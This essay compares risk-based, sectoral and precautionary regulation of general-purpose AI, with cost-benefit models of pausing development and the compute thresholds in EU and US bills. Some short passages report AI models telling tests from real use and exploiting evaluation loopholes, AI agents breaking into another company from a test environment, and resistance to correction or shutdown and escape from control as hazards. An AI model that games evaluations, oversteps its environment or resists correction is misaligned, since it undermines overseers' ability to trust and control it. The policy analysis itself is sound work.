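# Regulating General-Purpose AI by Risk, by Sector or by Precaution

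## Three approaches to regulating general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data, can do many tasks and can be built into many products. The language models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Governments can regulate such models in three broad ways. Risk-based regulation lets development continue and imposes duties that increase with the estimated danger of a model, a developer or a use. Sector-specific regulation covers the use of AI in one field, such as medicine or finance, and that field's regulator enforces it. Precautionary regulation restricts an activity before anyone has proven harm, often until the developer shows that it is safe.

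Models improve faster than evidence about their dangers accumulates, which is a problem for all three approaches. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Holding the models back also limits their benefits, since they already do useful work in healthcare and scientific research.

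### What a general-purpose model is

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into a variety of downstream products, regardless of how its developer puts it on the market. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so regulators must decide how much generality is significant.

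The generality comes from how the model is trained. A bank's older credit-scoring model learns from past loans, each labelled with whether the borrower repaid, and can only score loans. A language model starts with a task that has no particular use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers hide words in ordinary text and train the model to fill the gaps. To do that well across an enormous body of writing, the model has to build an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks that nobody trained it to do. Developers then refine the model, perhaps on a collection of radiological images, and build it into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content processing to the GPT-5 model. The difference between a model and a system matters in law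 because a duty on the model falls on its developer, while a duty on the system may fall on the hospital that bought it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers write these numbers as powers of ten because they are so large. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about twelve days. Lawmakers usually rely on training compute to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A threshold is the measured level above which a duty applies, and a tier is a group of models, developers or uses that carry the same duties.

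Deployment means making a system available for its intended use. A developer can deploy a model internally or to outsiders, through an app or a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Internal use often begins before any release to customers, so a rule that takes effect at the point of sale misses it. This gap has practical consequences. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 started from inside a test environment, according to Gulf News' *Trump administration reluctant to slow AI, Democrats see urgent need*.

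### Why one model is hard to regulate

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patient records, a bank uses the same model to sift loan applications, and a criminal uses it to search the hospital's software for a way in. The purpose, the data and the people checking the output differ in each case, but the model does not have to.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model is a poor target for regulation and would rather regulate uses and their effects. The same model can raise concerns about suitable content when it writes children's stories, and about invented citations and clients' secrets when it drafts a contract. Since these uses share no purpose, a rule aimed at the model can only target technical properties such as size and compute. These properties are weak guides to most of the harms, so such rules apply broadly but have little substance.

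General-purpose models are also harder to test. An evaluator can check the credit-scoring model against loans whose outcome is already known, count the errors, and have someone else repeat the count. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, so evaluators give it sample questions and infer how it will behave in real use, an inference that Wang and colleagues consider tenuous. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing could miss a dangerous capability.

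Regulators must also decide whom to hold responsible when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells the product. The first company may not know what the others do. Banks already face this problem because they remain answerable for tools that other companies made. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes how American guidance on model risk was developed for quantitative financial models and assumes a static model and stable data, which no longer holds. The rising cost of building models has also pushed financial firms towards paying for access to outside developers' models, which offer limited support for financial regulation.

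The case for regulating uses is persuasive for hospitals and banks, which have supervisors, but much weaker for criminals, who do not. Some hazards also come from a model's capabilities themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists help towards biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown, all dangers that narrow systems do not pose. The developer may be the only party a regulator can reach before these hazards cause damage. But most countries have to govern models built abroad by companies they can neither license nor tax, so the developer may be out of reach too.

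### Four questions that separate the approaches

The table gives each approach in its pure form.

| | Risk-based | Sector-specific | Precautionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the rule regulate? | Models, developers or uses, sorted into tiers | The use, whatever model lies behind it | The activity itself: training, release, or building a whole class of model |
| When does the state act? | When a model, developer or use enters a higher tier, and from then on | When AI enters the regulated field or does harm there | Before the activity begins or continues |
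| Who must prove what? | The developer shows that it has assessed and reduced the risk; the state needs grounds to stop it | The firm using AI shows that it meets the field's ordinary standards | The developer shows that the activity is safe enough |
| What happens under uncertainty? | Work continues, with more testing and reporting | The field's existing standard decides; work outside the field continues | Work waits |
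| Everyday precedent | Meat inspection | Bank lending | New medicines |

Risk-based regulation became popular in Britain in the 1990s, in response to complaints that the state was over-regulating industry. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes its main attraction as helping regulators decide where to use their limited time and staff by ranking dangers. European meat inspection works this way. Farmers and abattoirs share information about the animals, and only animals or carcasses that show signs of risk get a further examination.

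Fry uses a list by the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin of what a risk-based regulator must do: define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and tie the categories to institutions and resources. The first two tasks are political choices, even if the tables that follow from them are technical. The third is difficult for AI. An inspector can test meat for salmonella, but nobody has a comparable test for the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen. Fry, again following Black, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, where neither the probability nor the size of the harm can be calculated. A regulator can still draw tiers for these technologies, but it bases them on proxies such as compute.

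Sector-specific regulation avoids much of this by starting from harms that regulators already understand. A bank that lends unfairly has broken lending rules whether a clerk or a language model made the decision. Wang and colleagues note that regulators applied existing frameworks for employment, credit, housing and public benefits to task-specific AI for years before ChatGPT. Regulators can take this approach without a theory of what a general-purpose model is. Its weakness is that it misses uses outside every regulated sector, which may include a developer's internal use of its own models.

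Drug approval is the most familiar example of the precautionary approach. A company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted its evidence, and nobody has to prove the drug dangerous to keep it off the market. Meanwhile, patients whom the drug would help have to wait. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reports that Anthropic, which develops Claude, has cited America's drug and aviation regulators as models for regulating the AI industry. Precaution can also mean a permanent ban or a moratorium, which is a temporary ban that ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met.

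The analogy with medicines is limited because a drug trial tests a stated treatment for a stated illness, while a general-purpose model has no equivalent stated use. This makes evaluation a bigger problem for the precautionary approach than for the risk-based one. Under risk-based rules, a poor test leaves the regulator badly informed, but work continues. If developers must first prove safety, they cannot do so with a poor test, and the approval requirement may become a ban that no legislature voted for. Defenders of precaution can fairly reply that if nobody can show that a model is safe, that is a reason to wait.

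Actual laws mix the three approaches, so the labels fit single provisions better than whole statutes. The drug regulator, for example, is a sector regulator that takes a precautionary approach. The AI Act bans certain uses outright, such as social scoring. It defines high-risk uses largely by field, such as education, employment and critical infrastructure, and requires their providers to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before sale. It leaves minimal-risk systems unregulated. For the most capable general-purpose models, it adds duties concerning systemic risk, its term for the large-scale harm that such models could cause. American proposals also mix approaches. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill summarised in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), combines regular audits with an emergency power of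 suspension.

### From the 2021 proposal to the pause letter

The mixture in the AI Act is partly an accident of timing. When the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, most commercial AI did one job, and the proposal classified AI by its use. It treated software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, for example, but not spam filters. A model with no fixed use did not fit easily into this scheme. Member governments were already discussing the problem when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and ChatGPT's success made it urgent. In the 2023 negotiations, EU lawmakers kept the risk tiers for uses and added separate duties for general-purpose models.

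Other legislatures have been slower to distinguish general-purpose AI from systems built for a specific task. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill that would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind a system's outputs. Although a lender can list the factors in a credit score, the developer of a language model has no such list to disclose.

The precautionary approach entered public debate through an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It appeared on 22 March 2023, the same month as OpenAI's GPT-4, and eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange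 the pause quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The signatories cited society's earlier restraint on human cloning and human germline modification as precedents.

The request for a pause was narrower than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. The request was also vague in two ways that any statute would have to fix. First, the letter concerned more powerful models while the FAQs concerned larger ones, and developers can improve a model after its initial training without enlarging it. Second, the protocols were to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. The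 letter's notes cited as precedent a principle from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which requires only that AI systems pose no unreasonable safety risk. A regulator could apply this weaker standard to many products, but it is hard to name a general-purpose model that would meet the stronger one.

No leading developer announced a pause. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), in which signatories discussed what should happen next.

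### The question of pace in 2026

Models in late 2026 are far more capable than the one that prompted the letter, and they do much of their work as agents, taking many steps with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by how long a human programmer would need for the tasks they can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 managed four-minute tasks, while by February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about twelve hours, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Ability remains uneven. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and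 none met its standard for an employee. The pace of AI development became a political issue again largely because AI had begun to speed up that development. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company had recently been progressing roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed legislators, and in September the heads of several leading developers called for a slower pace. Crowell & Moring report that in one exit poll after the November midterm elections, 56% of American voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

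## How to decide whether slowing down is worth it

Slowing AI development postpones benefits and may buy some safety, so the obvious first step is to compare the two. A delay is worth its cost when

Δp × L > B

Here Δp is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the delay causes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and B is the value of the benefits that people receive later or never because of the delay. L and B have to be in the same units, usually money or years of life. A large danger does not justify a delay by itself, because Δp is zero if the danger would be just as large after a year's delay.

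To express L in dollars, an analyst needs a dollar value for the risk of death. Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of dying worth $100,000 per person. Suppose that delaying the next generation of frontier models by a year would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 2% to 1.9%. That reduction is worth $10,000 per person. Suppose also that the models would have been worth $4,000 a year to each person, roughly a tenth of average American consumption. The delay is then clearly worth it, and would be for any risk reduction above 0.04 percentage points, but modest changes to these assumptions would reverse the answer.

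| Change to the example | Safety gained, per person | Benefits postponed, per person | Worth delaying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Safety work lowers the risk only to 1.97% | $3,000 | $4,000 | No |
| Less careful developers catch up during the year, which adds back 0.07 points of risk | $3,000 | $4,000 | No |
| The models would also have cut that year's death rate by 0.1 points | $10,000 | $14,000 | No |

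The starting risk of 2% does not affect these calculations. A fall from 20% to 19.9% would give the same answers, although most people would find a 20% risk far more frightening.

The example also counts only people now alive. Adding future generations makes L much larger, perhaps enough to outweigh everything else. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that this calculation is a poor basis for public policy because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation that no democratic government could ask for. They also think it is unnecessary, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

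### The precautionary principle

Applying the inequality requires a probability estimate, and nobody has a reliable one for the worst AI risks. The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting without such an estimate, and it has a weak and a strong version.

Governments adopted the weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out the bad argument that a government must wait for proof, but it leaves open what the government should do instead. Because the measures must be cost-effective, the government still has to compare their costs and benefits.

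Scientists, lawyers and activists wrote the strong version, the Wingspread Statement, in 1998. It says that when an activity threatens health or the environment, society should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. It drops the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible, and it does not mention cost. The 2023 pause letter's demand for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" belongs to this tradition.

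The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal. If every threat of harm calls for precaution, the principle forbids the nuclear plant, the coal plant and going without electricity. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

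The objection applies well to AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. A pause that came too early might discredit later ones. An exemption for national security might move the work into military programmes with less oversight. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends. Each of these risks should be subtracted when estimating Δp, though they don't show that pausing is wrong.

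Sunstein kept a narrower principle for catastrophes. When regulators cannot assign probabilities and one option's worst case is far worse than the others', they may choose the option with the least bad worst case (the "maximin" rule). He added that the danger must be more than a bare possibility, and that removing it must not impose very large losses of its own.

People disagree about whether AI meets the second condition. If a delay mostly means waiting longer for better software, human extinction is plainly the worse of the two worst cases, and the principle favours delay. Bostrom argues that waiting would do more harm than that, because about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from illness and ageing that a superintelligence (AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields) might learn to cure. A defender of precaution can answer that a delay only postpones the cures, whereas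 extinction is permanent. That is true for humanity as a whole, but patients who die during the delay would never receive the cures.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones tried to work out how much risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simpler of two models in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Consumption per person grows at rate g while it runs, and each year carries a probability δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still there to enjoy it is e^(−δT). Society picks the T that maximises

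e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u is the wellbeing that a person gets from a given level of consumption. One more year adds growth worth g and costs a δ chance of losing everything. The two balance when

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, from a year of life worth $250,000 and annual consumption of $40,000. While v is below g/δ, society should keep going. As people become richer they have more to lose, v rises, and at some point they should stop.

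Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the long-run American growth rate, and tries two values of δ that the paper calls made up. If δ is 2% a year, g/δ is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so the AI should never run. If δ is 1%, the ratio is 10, so the AI should run. The answer changes at a δ of about 1.7%, well inside the range over which experts disagree.

How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. The best choice is then to run the AI for 40 years, which makes society 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, extra money loses its value faster, and wellbeing has an upper limit however high income rises. The best choice is then to run the AI for about four and a half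 years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% risk of extinction.

The second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble taken when society adopts the AI, and lets the AI save lives as well as raise incomes. It gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | The same, and the death rate halves | Infinite consumption at once, death rate unchanged |
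|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly moves the cutoff, while doubling life expectancy moves it a lot. Longer life is measured in the same units as lower extinction risk, so it does not lose its value as people grow richer. The promised medical advances therefore matter most in this calculation, and they are also among the hardest benefits to verify in advance.

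Jones acknowledges in the paper that both models have an important gap. Nothing in them makes the AI safer over time, so the only choice is to accept the risk or give up the technology. In the 2025 paper, Jones examined safety spending and found that, in most of the scenarios, the United States could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even if it gave no weight to future generations.

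### Waiting in order to learn

Delay lets people decide later with better information, a benefit economists call option value. It matters most when a decision is irreversible, because people gain less from avoiding a mistake they can undo.

Suppose a company has a model that will yield benefits of 10 a year for ten years if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a loss of 500. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40, so release passes a simple cost-benefit test. The company could instead wait a year, and the value of waiting depends on how it spends that year.

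| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 40 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 31 |
| Wait, and run a test that half of dangerous models pass | 56 |
| Wait, and find a repair that works on half of dangerous models | 60.5 |
| Wait, and learn for certain whether the model is dangerous | 81 |
| Release now, if withdrawal would limit the loss to 20 | 88 |

Delaying release for a year is worthwhile if it produces a decent safety test or a way to repair the model. Otherwise, it only costs money. A perfect test doubles the value of the project. But if the company can withdraw the model before it does much harm, it should release it immediately. Whether a delay is worthwhile in a real case therefore depends on how fast safety research advances and how much damage the developer can still undo.

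Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built this reasoning into a model of a whole economy. Each sector uses an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and the longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it thinks one is. If a disaster does come, some sectors will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when

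αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is this year's gain, where Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. It is the product of the current belief that a disaster is coming (μ), the rate at which it would arrive (λ), the chance that the sector is stuck with the technology (η), and what the sector would then lose. This last term depends on the damage d, the two growth rates gₙ and gₒ, and the rate ρ at which people discount the future. If every sector could switch back, η and therefore the whole right side would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

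The numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance of being stuck with the new technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever come falls to about 8%. Sectors should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Where the possible damage is small compared with the output, faster progress speeds adoption up.

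These long delays depend heavily on the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good, so no sector gains by adopting on the first day and none should. If the new technology started out twice as good, the same formula would imply that about a quarter of sectors should adopt immediately in the slower-growth case, but only about 4% in the faster one. This still supports gradual adoption, but the figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts for AI.

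The model also supports treating sectors differently. Firms adopt too early because they ignore part of the harm to others, and they may adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for a democracy. A single tax on AI use would slow every firm without changing that order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by leaving low-damage sectors free and keeping the new technology out of the others until a set date. The regulator would need some idea of the damage in each sector, and one general-purpose model may serve all the sectors.

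Their model assumes that society learns about harms simply by letting time pass. Gans (2025) replies, in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, that society can learn about many harms only by using the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives the examples of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, which are hard to measure in a laboratory. If harms are revealed only through use, delay postpones both the benefits and the knowledge of harms, so the need to learn is a reason to adopt faster.

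Gans's reply is strong for harms that build up visibly and that society can correct. For example, a school can stop using a chatbot after a bad year, even if some habits persist. But the reply is weak when the first clear sign of harm is a catastrophe. It also concerns adoption more than capability growth, so a government could accept it fully, encourage wide use of today's models, and still slow the training of more capable ones.

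*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from scaling up a technology and from waiting. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up, and it can never scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case outcome from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale in each period that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. If the firm goes slower than the cap, it may know something worrying, and the regulator loses nothing by letting it. They also prove that, for a technology with a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and judge how good or bad each level would be,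 and doing so is most of the difficulty with AI.

Some measures preserve the option to slow down later. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing (deliberately slowing capability growth) outweigh its drawbacks. They recommend preparations that have few downsides if the danger never appears, such as reporting on automated AI research and technology for verifying agreements. They argue that without these preparations, the kind of pacing they prefer will be impossible when a government wants it.

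### When to pause on the way to superintelligence

Bostrom's paper considers the largest possible benefit and reaches the conclusion least favourable to long delays. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy when

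(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

Few people would accept a 97% risk on this basis, and Bostrom does not recommend it. That figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, while most of the paper is about when to launch. If people have an average of 40 years left, about 2.5% of them die each year. With a 20% risk at launch, another year of safety work is then worth the wait only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. That is roughly fifty times the 0.04 points required in the example at the start of this section, because Bostrom counts more than a thousand years of life as a benefit of going ahead.

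The resulting delays are usually short, from nothing to a few years. They are longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. If research is very fast, the risk soon falls without a long delay, and if it is very slow, waiting does little to reduce the risk. Bostrom expects research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists and people can study it directly. For many settings, the best plan is therefore to develop quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. When safety tests are added, the best plan is to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures, rather than launch on a fixed date.

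All of this takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts the interests of people who already exist but not of those who might live later. Bostrom acknowledges that this is one perspective among several. The choice of perspective matters a great deal, because extinction would also prevent every future life, while a ten-year delay would prevent few of them. Even among people alive now, the old and the sick have reason to want an early launch, while the young and comfortable can wait. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the conclusion altogether and calls arguing for acceleration in present circumstances abhorrent.

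The newest of these models puts the pause earlier. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A month's pause reduces the total danger when

m × A > w

Here m is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the existing model for another month. If the research removes none of the later danger, m is zero and a pause only adds exposure to the existing model's danger.

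Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the probability of losing control at 75% over 18 months of full-speed development. The group also judges that a one-year pause would lower this to 40%. Gan assumes that fall and sets the benefit of research to match it, so that each month removes about 8% of later danger. Under these assumptions, a month of delay helps most at the start and does more harm than good after about month 16, because by then the existing model is already dangerous and little of the danger still lies ahead. A later pause is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and lessons from early models go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is month nine. Even then, the pause cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared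 with 45 for a pause at the start, so the disagreement with Bostrom about timing may matter less than whether anyone pauses at all.

The 75% is also far above most estimates; Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. A lower figure shrinks A and w in proportion, so a pause that reduces the danger still does so, but by fewer percentage points, while the postponed benefits stay the same. Starting from 5%, the same one-year pause would bring the risk down to about 1.9%. That 3.1-point reduction is worth around $310,000 per person at American values, far more than any plausible loss of services for a year. It also narrowly exceeds Bostrom's threshold, which is about 2.4 points at that level of risk. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, but if it is half as productive as Gan assumes, the reduction drops to about 1.9 points and the pause fails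 Bostrom's test, though it still passes the first one easily.

### A benefit-against-risk test in a bill

American legislators have proposed making this kind of comparison a legal standard. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, licensed private assessors called independent verification organizations would judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a frontier model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The test covers a developer's internal use as well as release to customers.

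| Quantity | What the definitions settle | What the assessor must still estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Anticipated benefits count, weighted by probability | Whose benefits, over how many years, and compared with which existing model |
| Type of catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | The chance of each listed route: help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and escape from control |
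| Size of catastrophe | Only the minimum | How far beyond the minimum the harm could go, and what a life is worth |
| Safeguards | They must be adequate | How much each one lowers the probability |

The third row determines the outcome in most cases. Fifty deaths, valued at $10 million each, are a loss of $500 million. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $5 million, which is trivial compared with the benefits of a model with millions of users. At the same value per death, the death of everyone in the United States would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $3.4 billion, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance is an expected loss of $340 billion. The model's benefits might outweigh the first figure but not the second, and no existing test can show which probability is closer to the truth.

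Different but defensible assumptions about benefits change the answer just as much. Under the same definition, an assessor who used Jones's second model with γ at 3 and no medical gains would refuse a risk of extinction above 1.9%, while one who accepted Bostrom's simplest assumptions could approve a risk of 90%. The Commerce Department could narrow this range when it writes the minimum requirements for assessments, for example by fixing the value of life, the time horizon and the list of benefits to count.

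The definition also limits which risks count but puts no similar limit on benefits. Only large, single incidents of the listed kinds count as catastrophic risk, so a fraud that took a little money from millions of people in separate incidents would not count. Limiting risks this way suits a law about catastrophes, but it tilts the comparison towards approval.

The most important difference from the rule at the start of this section is that the bill compares total expected benefits with total expected losses. Suppose a model brings expected benefits of $500 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $400 billion, and a safeguard costing $1 billion would halve the loss. The safeguard is worth buying, but the model meets the bill's definition without it. The bill also allows more risk when the benefits are greater, and Jones suspects that the AI with the most to offer is also the most likely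 to be dangerous.

The definition has the same weakness when the choice is whether to delay. In the ten-year example above, releasing the model immediately was worth 40, so its benefits outweighed its risk and it would pass. Waiting a year for a good test was worth 81, but an assessor applying the definition literally would have no reason to ask for that year. Congress could fix this by also requiring any further safeguard, test or delay that reduces expected harm by more than it costs.

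## Thresholds that decide which models and companies are covered

The FRONTIER Act's benefit test applies only to the largest developers, so the bill must define which developers those are. Training compute is the usual starting point because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives two further reasons. Large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which a regulator can track. The size of a training run also roughly predicts how capable the model will be, through regular relationships known as "scaling laws".

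### Estimating training compute

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model learns from. Predicting the next token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

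Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The model is well above a 10^25 line and well below a 10^26 line. The developer would need almost 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters. The example is close to a real case: Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25. (FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the type of arithmetic involved.)

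Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is the number of parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time needs 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same text. It stays below both thresholds despite being larger than the model in the example.

A developer can check the estimate against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and the running time.

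Developers often publish too little for outsiders to calculate a model's training compute. In such cases, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold therefore needs the developer's own records.

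### The legal triggers compared

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have them. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the developer of a model above the threshold can contest the classification by arguing that the model lacks such capabilities.

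American lawmakers have preferred fixed thresholds, sometimes combined with a test of the company's size. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations and places its fuller duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill with the benefit test, sorts developers into three tiers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) and the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 each have a single tier. The pause would apply from 10^25, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

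| Law or bill | Training compute | Size of company | Other ways in or out | Who can move the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Above 10^25, as a presumption | No test | Commission can designate a model; developer can rebut the presumption | The Commission |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Above 10^26 | For fuller duties, revenue above $500 million in the previous year | None | The legislature |
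| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | Above 10^26 | No test | None | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | None | As above |
| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | None | As above |
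| S. 2938 | Above 10^26 | No test | None | The Energy Secretary proposes, Congress approves |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | At least 10^25 | No test | A separate, permanent ban depends on capability | The secretary of a new AI department, every year |

The FRONTIER Act's financial tests cover a developer and its affiliates together and must be recalculated on the first day of every month. AI spending includes security and evaluation as well as training, so a developer moves closer to the next tier when it spends more on safety.

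A developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests to enter a tier. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earns anything. It would miss both the top and middle tiers and face only the basic duties of a frontier developer. This gap is awkward because the bill also covers internal use.

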